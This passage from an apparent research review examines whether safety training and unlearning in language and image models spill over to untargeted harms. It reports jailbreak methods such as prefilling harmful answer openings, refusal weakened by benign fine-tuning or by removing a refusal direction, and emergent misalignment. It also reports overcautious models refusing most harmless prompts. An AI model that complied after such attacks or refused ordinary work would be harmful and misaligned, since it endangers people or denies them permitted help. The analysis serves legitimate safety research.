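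A weaker tendency to decline could even explain the rise in biased answers. One test question describes a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asks which is a religious extremist, although the text gives no grounds for choosing. The original Qwen declined to label either friend, but after safety unlearning it suggested that the Muslim friend might be the stricter one. Training a model not to decline could produce this answer even if the model represented bias and physical safety separately.

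Unlearning lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than two points, but the researchers had chosen when to stop training partly by watching those scores. In the Qwen safety run, the model's first words on off-target prompts moved steadily further from the original model's as training continued. The amount of spillover therefore depends on when training stops, and a knowledge test doesn't reveal it.

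Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 138 models fine-tuned this way, most of them with small adapters and 1,600 examples. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the training had mainly weakened refusal itself. A study of spillover therefore needs a comparison model trained for equally long on harmless examples. Only losses beyond those in the comparison model can be attributed to the chosen domain.

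### Does overlap between concepts predict the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the difference between the two interventions to how much the concepts overlap inside the original model. For each concept, they took 200 prompts, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 5, subtracted an average, and found the direction along which the activations varied most. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations for the other concepts. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other concept. Both patterns match how the interventions' effects spread to other concepts, which the team describes as a notable correlation.

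The evidence for this is thin, because a match across only two interventions could easily arise by chance. The safety direction also overlapped with toxicity, yet Mistral's toxicity score fell by only 3.5 points, which doesn't fit well. The team chose layer 5 because earlier work suggested that models begin deciding whether to refuse in the early to middle layers. But the previous section showed that different kinds of refusal can look separate at one layer and shared at another.

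The team's method for finding the directions is also a problem. If they subtracted the concept's own average, the direction of greatest variation shows how cybersecurity prompts differ from one another, such as in length or format, and may miss what they have in common. A difference-in-means direction would avoid this.

Even if the measurement were sound, the breadth of the safety prompts could also explain why overlap and spillover rise together, without one causing the other. A varied set of prompts is likely to produce a direction that overlaps with many concepts, and training on such a set is likely to affect many kinds of refusal. To separate the two explanations, researchers could intervene on all seven domains with prompt sets of equal size and variety. That would give 42 pairs of target and off-target domains, compared with 12 in this study, and enough variation to check whether overlap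 predicts spillover better than breadth does.

### Restoring the other refusals

The team then tried to limit the damage by also training on "retained" examples, in which the model refused requests in the other domains and answered ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for the safety intervention.

| Domain | Mistral: unlearning alone | Unlearning with retained examples | Fine-tuning with retained examples | Qwen: unlearning alone | Unlearning with retained examples | Fine-tuning with retained examples |
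|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 36.6 | 40.9 | 27.7 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 10 | 69.5 | 99 | 13 | 55 | 75 |
| Bias | 39.5 | 56.5 | 96 | 62 | 70 | 85 |
| Privacy | 9.5 | 18 | 43 | 25 | 25 | 35.5 |
| Harmless prompts | 34.5 | 38 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 18 | 21 |

With unlearning, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but its bias score regained only 30% of what it had lost. Qwen recovered about half of its cybersecurity refusals and a fifth of what it had lost on bias. Fine-tuning with retained examples restored more, though Qwen's MMLU score fell from 71.7 to 63, a sign of general damage.

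The most informative case is the fine-tuned Mistral, which refused 99% of cybersecurity requests but only 27.7% of safety requests and 11.5% of harmless prompts. Training can therefore produce different refusal rates in different domains, even if the refusals share a mechanism. But the recovery came from training directly on the other domains, so it may not extend to a harm that the developer left out of the retained examples.

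### Training protection against a single harm

Developers more often want to strengthen protection, and two studies have trained on one harm and tested others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did so with a method that leaves refusals alone and disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. If h₀ is the original model's activation on a harmful text and h is the edited model's, the training minimises

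max(0, cos(h₀, h)).

The loss reaches zero when the two activations, h and h₀, are perpendicular. For example, if h₀ is (3, 4), the loss is zero when h is (4, −3). A second term keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. The edited model tends to break down when it starts to produce something harmful, so any protection in other categories need not depend on a shared refusal mechanism.

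The team divided its training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. It then tested every model on all six categories with six attacks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, such as writing the beginning of a harmful answer for it. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category. How well it resisted them in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to its training data. Training on the broad category "harmful and illegal activities" improved resistance in other categories more than training on cybercrime did.

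Training on cybersecurity had narrow effects in both studies, whether it weakened protection or strengthened it. The local effect that Mushtaq and colleagues found is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one training method. However, a category as broad as "harmful and illegal activities" probably contains material that also belongs in other categories, including cybercrime. This overlap could explain much of the category's wider effect without a common harm direction. Transfer from cybercrime to unrelated harms would be better evidence of such a direction, but that transfer was weaker.

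A model can also resist attacks by failing to answer more requests of every kind. After training on all the harm categories, Llama-3-8B failed to answer 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%, and Mistral-7B failed to answer 3.4%, up from 2.0%. These increases are small, but comparing the categories requires the same figure for each of the six models.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports on training a model to refuse harmful political prompts. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on broader safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, although all the harmful training prompts were political. This is a large apparent spillover, but the same model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. A model that refuses most things that look risky will do well on almost any safety benchmark, so the paper treats the safety gain as inseparable from the needless refusals.

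The study also found that refusals became more selective after adding examples from both sides of the boundary, including political requests that deserved an answer. Needless refusals near the boundary fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A fairer test of spillover would start from a selective model like this one and repeat the training for several harms. The model's refusals of other harms would then be harder to dismiss as general caution. This would be the most direct test for refusal training, but it has not yet been done.

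### Reducing one bias can raise or lower another

Research on social bias has tested many more combinations of targeted and untargeted categories, and it shows that reducing one bias sometimes reduces others and sometimes increases them. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models. Each of the 160 experiments targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession and measured all four, for a total of 640 measurements.

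They used StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model chooses between a stereotyped continuation of a sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. The stereotype score SS is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score LMS is the percentage in which it prefers one of the two relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. The main measure combines them:

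ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

The combined score improved significantly on the target in 20.6% of experiments and worsened significantly off target in 31.5% of measurements. These figures don't show whether off-target effects were more often harmful than helpful, because they don't include the share of off-target measurements that improved. In many runs, stereotyping decreased on the target and increased elsewhere, but in other runs it decreased both on and off target.

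ICAT can also fall without bias increasing. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If an intervention lowers SS to 55 but LMS to 75, the score falls to 67.5, although the model now prefers stereotypes less often. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, most of all in small ones. The average ICAT score for professions fell by 3.16 points when the team targeted stereotypes about professions and by 3.20 when it targeted stereotypes about race. Such similar drops would be expected if the interventions caused general damage.

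Several of the interventions also failed in most runs to reduce the bias they targeted. Ablating a bias direction at a single late layer reduced stereotyping on the target in only 35% of runs. Ablation over five layers did so in 42.5%, and instructions in the prompt in 45%. When an intervention doesn't reduce the target bias, a change in another bias is weak evidence of how the two are linked.

BiasEdit, which edits a small part of the weights, reduced the target bias in 72.5% of runs and produced the three largest beneficial spillovers, but in one of those three, coherence fell by more than 20%. Religion showed the largest effects in both directions. Chand and colleagues attribute this partly to religion's entanglement with race and gender, and partly to the small sample. StereoSet had only 78 usable examples about religion, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points, compared with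 0.1 for race.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used larger samples and found a more specific pattern. They trained three models on the gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Half the questions in BBQ give enough information to identify the right person. For the rest, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. One of these mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is the good one.

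When the team combined both kinds of question, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but separating them revealed some losses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the attributes.

| Attribute | Mistral: unclear | Mistral: clear | Llama: unclear | Llama: clear | Qwen: unclear | Qwen: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.8 | +29.6 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
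| Race | +6.6 | +25.5 | +11.6 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | +26.7 | −4.0 | +9.1 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | +33.2 | −5.6 | +12.6 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | −14.3 | +20.3 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

All three models became significantly less accurate on unclear questions about physical appearance. Llama also did significantly worse on sexual orientation and disability. Paraschou and colleagues interpret these losses as bias spilling over from gender to other attributes.

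Alternatively, the models may have become more likely to name a person. That would raise accuracy on clear questions and lower it on unclear ones, which is the pattern for every attribute that got worse. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from growing prejudice, because it doesn't measure whether the wrong answers followed the stereotype. But the models didn't shift uniformly towards naming people, since accuracy on gender and race improved for both kinds of question.

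The training and test questions both came from BBQ, so the models may have improved by learning how its questions work, without becoming fairer in other settings. Some of Mistral's improvement may also come from learning to reply in the required format, which it had often failed to do before. Llama and Qwen almost always followed the format from the start, so learning it can't explain their losses on physical appearance.

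Earlier evidence was more favourable. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) used small models trained on biased and anti-biased sentences to adjust a larger model's word choices. In a test on GPT-2 Small, reducing one bias usually reduced stereotyping on the others too, with gender as the exception. The newer studies, which cover larger models and more methods, show that this result does not hold generally.

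### When narrow harmful training spreads

In the reverse case, called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first described this in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later work traced the effect to shared directions in the models' activations and to features resembling a "toxic persona". If that is right, a model's harmful behaviours have something in common that training can strengthen and suppression might weaken.

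It is still unclear how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Training on about 40 examples of good advice then reversed most of the change, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But this apparent resistance came largely from answer length, because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, further training on bad advice made the model misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to sudden changes in the trained weights, but these did not reliably accompany the change in behaviour.

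Mushtaq and colleagues also call their results emergent misalignment, but the effect looks different from the one Rao and colleagues found. Mushtaq and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests, while Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to harmless questions and handled harmful requests largely as before. A shared tendency towards bad behaviour could explain the harmful answers to harmless questions, but the increased compliance is easier to explain as a change in when the model refuses.

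## Removing hazardous knowledge and measuring the damage by distance

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons. Studies of unlearning provide the most detailed evidence on how damage spreads to other subjects, because researchers can write factual questions at many distances from the removed subject, from closely related to unrelated, and mark the answers right or wrong. It is much harder to judge the distance between concepts such as nudity and hate.

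### Forget and retain objectives

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss with two parts, which Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write as

L = α₁ L_forget + α₂ L_retain.

The first part comes from a forget set of texts about the hazardous subject, and the second from a retain set of ordinary texts. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts.

Methods differ mainly in the forget part. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget texts badly. RMU, described in the opening section, minimises

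‖h(x) − cu‖²

on the forget texts, where h(x) is an activation, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the length of the vector that the activation should match. On the retain texts it minimises ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², where h₀(x) is the original model's activation.

The forget part penalises the model for succeeding on certain texts, but it doesn't specify how the model should fail. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the fact, by losing the meaning of "capital", or by no longer treating "is" as a cue for an answer. In the paper's test, unlearning this sentence weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the sentence about Paris.

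The retain part limits such damage, but only for material that resembles the retain set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for a simple linear classifier that can fit all its training data. They replaced the labels of the forgotten examples with random ones and kept training on every retained example. In the limit, the classifier treats the retained examples exactly as a model retrained from scratch would. But a new example x may be partly made up of features from the forgotten examples. If that part is v and the retrained model's weights are w, the unlearned model's score for x is

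w · x − w · v.

If the retrained model would give x a score of 2, of which 0.5 comes from v, the unlearned model gives x a score of 1.5. More training on the retained examples can't correct this because the unlearned model already fits them.

### Why an average hides the damage

Developers usually check for side effects with a broad test such as MMLU. If 2% of its questions were close to the forgotten subject and accuracy on them fell by 30 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only 0.6 points.

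Dolgova and Stich found a real case of this in an image classifier with 100 classes. They made the classifier unlearn half of its training pictures of couches, using a method called Influence Unlearning, and compared it with a classifier retrained without those pictures. The unlearned model's accuracy on all test pictures was 71.5%, close to the retrained model's 72.1%, but its accuracy on new pictures of couches was 32.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model. The unlearned model still recognised 70.6% of the couches it was supposed to forget, while the retrained model recognised 47.4%, so more thorough forgetting does not explain the extra damage to other couches.

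*RA²* (2026) reports that some unlearned language models keep their MMLU scores but fail the same harmless task when the question includes material close to the forgotten subject.

### RippleBench

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replaced the single average with a curve. Let U(θ, c) be the accuracy of model θ on questions about a concept c, and let θ' be the model after unlearning. The damage to the concept is

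Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ', c).

The ripple curve R(x) is the average of Δ over all concepts at distance x from the target. If accuracy fell by 30 points on the closest concepts and by 2 points on the most distant ones, the curve would start at 30 and end at 2. If the curve stayed at 30 throughout, the obvious explanation would be general damage to the model.

To build the test, the team started with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 reduced these to 584 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, a search system listed the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article. This produced 352,961 different questions.

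The team measured distance mainly by the cosine similarity between two articles' embeddings, which came from a separate text-embedding model, bge-base. They also used an article's rank in the list. For influenza B virus, other influenza viruses are among the first ten or so articles, rhinoviruses rank between 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250 and 500. Articles beyond rank 500 are mostly unrelated.

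The scale has some errors. The neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange, for example, include an album of the same name and an article on the colour orange. But paid raters agreed with its broad divisions, picking the closer article 85% to 97% of the time when one was among the ten closest and the other was far away. The raters' accuracy in answering the questions barely changed with distance, so the curves don't simply reflect harder questions near the target.

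Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. Every method did the most damage near the target, and accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all of them. The recovery was smoothest with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one with no knowledge of the subject. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, caused steep losses at every distance. So did TAR, which is designed to make the unlearning hard to undo. In earlier MMLU tests, the same eight methods had shown little loss of general ability.

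If related concepts overlap, we would expect the damage to fade with distance, as it does in the fading curves. General damage better explains much of what TAR and GradDiff did. Both can occur together, since all eight methods caused some loss even on distant topics.

The damage also depended on when training stopped. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily from one saved version of the model to the next, while with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered. Methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to do more damage far from it, so a fair comparison would hold the amount of forgetting constant.

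Accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on the questions about their closest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. However, the two sets of questions also differ in how often each letter is the correct answer. In RippleBench, the correct answer is C 44.1% of the time and B 37.6% of the time. A damaged model that always answered C would therefore score 44%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. This imbalance matters if unlearning makes a model favour one letter, although the team argues that it doesn't matter because the original and unlearned models face the same questions. Shuffling the answers would remove the problem.

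### Does the damage depend on the model?

The team repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and found nearly identical curves. They conclude that the curve depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. Most of this evidence comes from ELM, which they ran on all four model families. According to the list of experiments, they ran RMU only on Llama and Zephyr. Zephyr is also a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so only three of the four families were trained independently.

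If each model arranged biology in its own way, and that arrangement decided what unlearning damaged, the curves should differ. Their similarity is therefore some evidence against model-specific geometry as the main cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team measured the distances with bge-base, which is not one of the models it unlearned. Suppose unlearning anthrax damaged knowledge of vaccines in one model and of antibiotics in another. If both subjects were equally far from anthrax in bge-base, the two curves would look the same even though the models had lost different knowledge.

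The models may also have similar geometry because they learned from similar text, in which case a shared representation would predict identical curves. To separate these possibilities, researchers could compare the models' losses question by question and test whether distances in a model's own activations predict its losses better than distances in another model's activations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) took a step toward this test by measuring distance in representation space, and found that retained examples closer to the forget set changed more after unlearning.

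A more direct approach is to change the model and hold everything else constant. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles but separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. For between 0% and 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, biology articles could change only a small group of weights (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer). The longer this restriction lasted, the further apart the activations for biology and other text became.

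The team then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models did. With the third method it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the difference was within the margin of error. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

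This is strong evidence that a model's organisation affects how far damage spreads, so the RippleBench result can't mean that only the method matters. But separating biology also confined it to a small part of the network, which alone may make unlearning easier. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. The models also had only 254 million weights, far fewer than those in RippleBench.

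### Forgetting things that overlap with something else

Li and colleagues tested the same models with two kinds of unlearning request. One listed entities whose whitened representations overlapped strongly with those of another group of entities that it didn't name. The other listed the same number of random entities. A judge model then scored answers about each entity as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the average fall in score across three areas of knowledge and two unlearning methods. The rows for individual models are unweighted averages of the published results.

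| Model | Unnamed group, overlapping request | Unnamed group, random request | Unrelated knowledge, overlapping request | Unrelated knowledge, random request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.420 | 0.042 | 0.097 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.242 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Both | 0.331 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.027 |

Forgetting the overlapping entities damaged the unnamed group about six times as much as forgetting random ones did. We would expect this if the representations were shared. Unrelated knowledge was damaged less, which suggests that general damage can't explain the whole effect.

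However, Li and colleagues matched the requests by size, not by how much the models forgot. If the models forgot the overlapping entities more thoroughly, stronger unlearning could explain some of the extra damage. This is a serious concern for Llama, where unrelated knowledge hardly changed after the random request but fell by 0.097 after the overlapping one. The Qwen results are more convincing because unrelated knowledge fell by similar amounts after both requests, yet the unnamed group lost about four times as much after the overlapping request as after the random one.

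The random entities may also have been less similar in meaning to the unnamed group. A stricter comparison would match the two requests on similarity of meaning as well as on the amount forgotten. Even without that comparison, the result gives developers a reason to test knowledge outside the removal request.

### Predicting the damage in advance

If overlap causes much of the damage, we should be able to estimate the damage before unlearning. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this in *PREUNLEARN* with 100 forget sets, each made of 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods. They measured the damage mainly by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text.

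On average, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same topic, and least on passages about different topics. This order held for both models and all three methods. The team also wrote multiple-choice questions for one combination, Llama with gradient ascent.

| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
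| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for an effect of distance, because accuracy fell nearly as much on different topics as on the same topic. Perplexity rose much less on different topics. The gradient ascent in this study had no retain part, so some general damage is expected. With the other two methods, perplexity on the forget set rose by at most 65%, compared with nearly thirteenfold for gradient ascent on Qwen.

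To predict the damage, Su and colleagues first divided the change on each test set e by the change on the forget set f:

ρ = log(Pₑ after / Pₑ before) / log(P_f after / P_f before),

where P is perplexity. If perplexity rose fourfold on the forget set and twofold on the test set, ρ would be 0.5. This partly corrects for differences in how much each model forgot. They then trained simple statistical models to predict ρ from 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings.

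That distance was the best single predictor of the damage, which was smaller when the two sets were further apart. As in RippleBench, a separate embedding model measured the distance, so much of the pattern can be seen in the texts without examining the model that will undergo unlearning. This doesn't rule out shared representation, because a language model may place texts close together for the same reasons as the embedding model.

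On topics left out of training, the best predictors explained 53% to 87% of the variation in ρ, depending on the model and unlearning method. Their ability to rank risky cases is less clear. For the method UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across the two models in one place, but 0.59 for Llama in another. Some of the predictors' success may also come from separating passages on the same topic from passages on other topics, which is easy. Predicting which distant topics will be damaged most would be more useful to a developer.

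Dolgova and Stich derived a formula for a simpler case, a linear model that unlearns one example f by gradient ascent. The extra error on a retained example q, compared with a retrained model, is approximately

k (q · f)²,

where k is the same for every q. Doubling the overlap therefore quadruples the extra error. Because the overlap is squared, an example that points directly away from f suffers as much as one that points the same way. In their image classifiers, the largest errors were also on pictures similar to the forgotten ones.

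They also describe a check that needs little compute. It takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set in a copy of the model, sorts the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, and measures where accuracy has fallen. The largest drops show which neighbourhood needs protection. They have tested this only on image classifiers, but the same check could measure refusals or harmful answers in each category.

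Some of the damage also depends on what the model learns in place of the forgotten material. Dolgova and Stich replaced random labels with the predictions of a small classifier trained on similar retained pictures. For the class that lost half its pictures, the results differed from those of the retrained model by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.4 to 24.3 points for six existing methods. The tests in *SELECT* showed that erasure in image models also depended on the replacement concept.

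### The direction of unlearning can change refusals

RMU usually pushes activations on hazardous text in a random direction. Dang and colleagues asked what happens if that direction has a meaning. Their method minimises

‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + cw)‖²

on the forget texts, where w is a direction for a chosen concept. To find one for refusal, they trained a classifier to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones by the model's activations. They then used either this direction or a random one to unlearn the same biology and cybersecurity texts. The table shows how often the models refused harmless instructions, along with their accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

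| Model | Direction | Harmless instructions refused | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None (original model) | 3.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 4.8% | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 100.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | None (original model) | 8.6% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 9.6% | 26.0% | 54.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal | 37.5% | 26.7% | 51.7% |

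Both versions of Llama lost a similar amount of hazardous knowledge, but one still answered almost every harmless instruction and the other refused them all. Because both had unlearned the same subject, the direction used for unlearning must have caused the difference. So a model that refuses more requests about hate after unlearning biology doesn't necessarily represent the two subjects in a related way. A developer would have to repeat the unlearning with other directions before concluding that it does.

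The retain set consisted of Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training directly protected the model's behaviour in conversation. This may explain why the effect reached ordinary instructions. The problem didn't show up in MMLU scores.

Dang and colleagues also trained models to remove the refusal direction from their activations on the forget texts. Llama then refused 1.9% of harmful instructions, down from 98.1%, while its WMDP accuracy fell to 38.4%. A developer who checked only WMDP would have thought this model was safer. Removing a random direction left the refusal rate at 98.1%, but this comparison is a poor control because the model forgot almost nothing.

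The team counted refusals by looking for set phrases such as "As an AI language model", so the exact rates are uncertain. But the method also changed behaviour that the team measured in other ways. A direction for truthfulness raised the scores of both models tested by 7.3 points on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while a random direction raised them by less than 1 point.

Unlearning with a random direction can damage other abilities. When asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, one Mistral model trained this way gave neither answer for 93.2% of the positive reviews, although the original model always gave one or the other. If the test had counted only "negative" answers as errors, this failure would have looked like an improvement.

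### From lost knowledge to harmful behaviour

Removing hazardous knowledge can reduce harm that depends on specialised facts. If a model no longer knows how a pathogen spreads, bypassing its refusals is less useful. But writing a racist joke or a violent scene takes little specialised knowledge. A ripple curve around anthrax is therefore weak evidence of whether the model will produce hateful or violent content, even if it measures exactly how much immunology the model has lost.

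A model's wrong answers on a test don't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* notes that retraining on unrelated biology text can bring back supposedly unlearned facts. Its explanation is that unlearning disrupted harmless concepts that those facts depend on, and retraining repaired them. If so, some of the apparent loss of hazardous knowledge came from damage to neighbouring concepts.

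A model can also give fewer harmful answers while keeping related knowledge. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100 harmful requests, using several methods that make harmful answers less likely, including the circuit breakers described earlier. They then tested the models on 100 other harmful requests. The attack that supplies the beginning of a harmful answer succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 87% of the time without protection, 88% after ordinary refusal training, and never after training with circuit breakers. The model with circuit breakers refused 5.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.0%, so greater caution is unlikely to explain the result.

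Another of their methods, Safe Unlearning, protected Llama about as well but raised these needless refusals to 29.6%. The model still gave useful answers to 97% of 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works. Part of what it lost was the ability to begin a harmful answer. For one harmful request, the probability of a word in the usual opening phrase, "Here are some ways", fell almost to zero, while a similar opening to an answer about business etiquette remained likely. The team treats very high perplexity on harmful answers as a sign of unlearning, but it could therefore reflect a blocked opening as well as missing knowledge.

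The protection evidently extended beyond the requests used in training, but the experiment did not test whether it spreads from one category of harm to another. Zhang and colleagues split the requests at random, so both halves contained similar kinds of harm, and many of the answers shared steps and phrases.

They also tested the Safe Unlearning version of Llama on 16 other risk categories, using an attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. Protection was weaker for discrimination, hate and harm to children, and the attack also succeeded in some cases involving violence, privacy and sexual content. The team attributes this to these harms often being subtle or dependent on context, which leaves no definite set of facts to remove. Each category had only 15 questions, so small differences between categories mean little, but the overall pattern suggests that protection learned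 from explicit instructions for crimes may not extend equally to every other harm.

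## Whether detectors create the apparent spillover

Automatic detectors produced most of the scores for violence, hate and other off-target harms in the studies above. These scores can fall even if the harm hasn't changed. The test categories may overlap, so that removing nudity also removes pictures from the violence count. The detector may give one label covering all kinds of harm, or share its embeddings with the model that supplied the training reward. It may also label broken pictures as safe.

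### Pictures that count for two harms

Suppose a model draws 100 pictures from violence prompts. Of these, 20 show only violence, 15 show only nudity, 5 show both and 60 show neither. If the "violence" score is the share of pictures flagged by either a violence detector or a nudity detector, it is 40%. An edit then removes all nudity and changes nothing else. The 15 nude pictures become harmless and the 5 mixed ones are still violent, so the score falls to 25%, even though the model draws 25 violent pictures both before and after the edit.

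Leaving out every picture that originally contained nudity removes the problem. In the example, 20 of the remaining 80 pictures are violent before the edit and 20 after it, so the rate stays at 25%.

This kind of overlap can occur in I2P because its prompts come from an image search and one prompt can belong to several categories. For example, the dataset page *i2p adversarial split* lists a prompt about a sad prisoner holding an iPad under both illegal activity and self-harm. The detectors flagged all the pictures generated from that prompt, but none for nudity.

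Schramowski and colleagues did not publish how often each category's prompts lead to nudity. But researchers could calculate this from their dataset, which records, for every prompt, the share of ten pictures that NudeNet flagged and the share that Q16 flagged.

The body-part counts that Kumar and colleagues published suggest that, at most, roughly 8% of the original model's pictures for non-sexual prompts contained nudity. NudeNet found 304 exposed breasts, genitalia and buttocks in the model's pictures for all 4,703 prompts. The sexual category has four keywords with up to 250 results each, so at least 3,703 prompts lie outside it. The 8% figure assumes that every detection came from a different picture and none came from a sexual prompt. The real share is probably much lower, although NudeNet misses some nudity.

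The average non-sexual rate fell by about 27 percentage points with SafeDiffusion-R1 and by about 10 with ESD at its weakest setting. Overlap with visible nudity could therefore explain part of ESD's drop, but less than half of SafeDiffusion-R1's.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 provides another check, because its developers filtered sexual images out of the training data. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 417 of its I2P pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, the rate for sexual prompts fell from 35% to 29%, but the average for the other six categories rose from 40.5% to 42.7%. If nudity had been inflating those six rates much, roughly halving it should have lowered them. However, version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, which could itself have raised the rates.

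### One verdict for every harm

Q16 classifies a picture as inappropriate or not, without identifying whether it shows violence or hate. The prompt about the prisoner describes a gloomy mood but no crime or injury. An edit that made the model's pictures more cheerful could therefore lower the scores for illegal activity and self-harm without removing either.

Whether Q16 flags an image also depends on the cutoff its developers chose. Its human ratings ran from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), and the version for I2P counts an average below 2.5 as inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues had used a lower cutoff of 1.5 to search two large photo collections, which they found "conservative but reliable".

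Q16 also flags some harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false positive rate, the share of harmless pictures that the detectors flag, from the pictures the detectors still flagged under the strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion. The estimates were 14% for violence prompts, 13% for shocking ones and 6% for sexual ones. The team assumed that most of these flagged pictures were harmless, but did not check this against human labels.

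A change in the false positive rate can look like spillover. Let p be the true share of harmful pictures and f the false positive rate, and suppose the detector catches every harmful picture. It then flags a share of

p + f(1 − p).

Suppose a detector catches every violent picture but also flags 14% of harmless ones. If it flags 43% of all pictures, about 34% are actually violent. If an edit then makes harmless pictures look less gloomy, so that the detector flags only 8% of them, the total flagged falls to 39% even though the share of violent pictures hasn't changed. ESD lowered the violence rate from 43% to 37%, so a change in false positives could explain much of a fall that size.

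### When the reward and the detector are related

SafeDiffusion-R1 used HPSv2 as its reward model and Q16 as its detector, both built on CLIP. Let b and g be Q16's text embeddings for inappropriate and acceptable images, scaled to length 1. Q16 flags a picture with embedding i when i · (g − b) is negative. The reward was higher for pictures with a higher i · v, where v is the safety direction. Both models therefore measure how far a picture lies along a direction from unsafe to safe.

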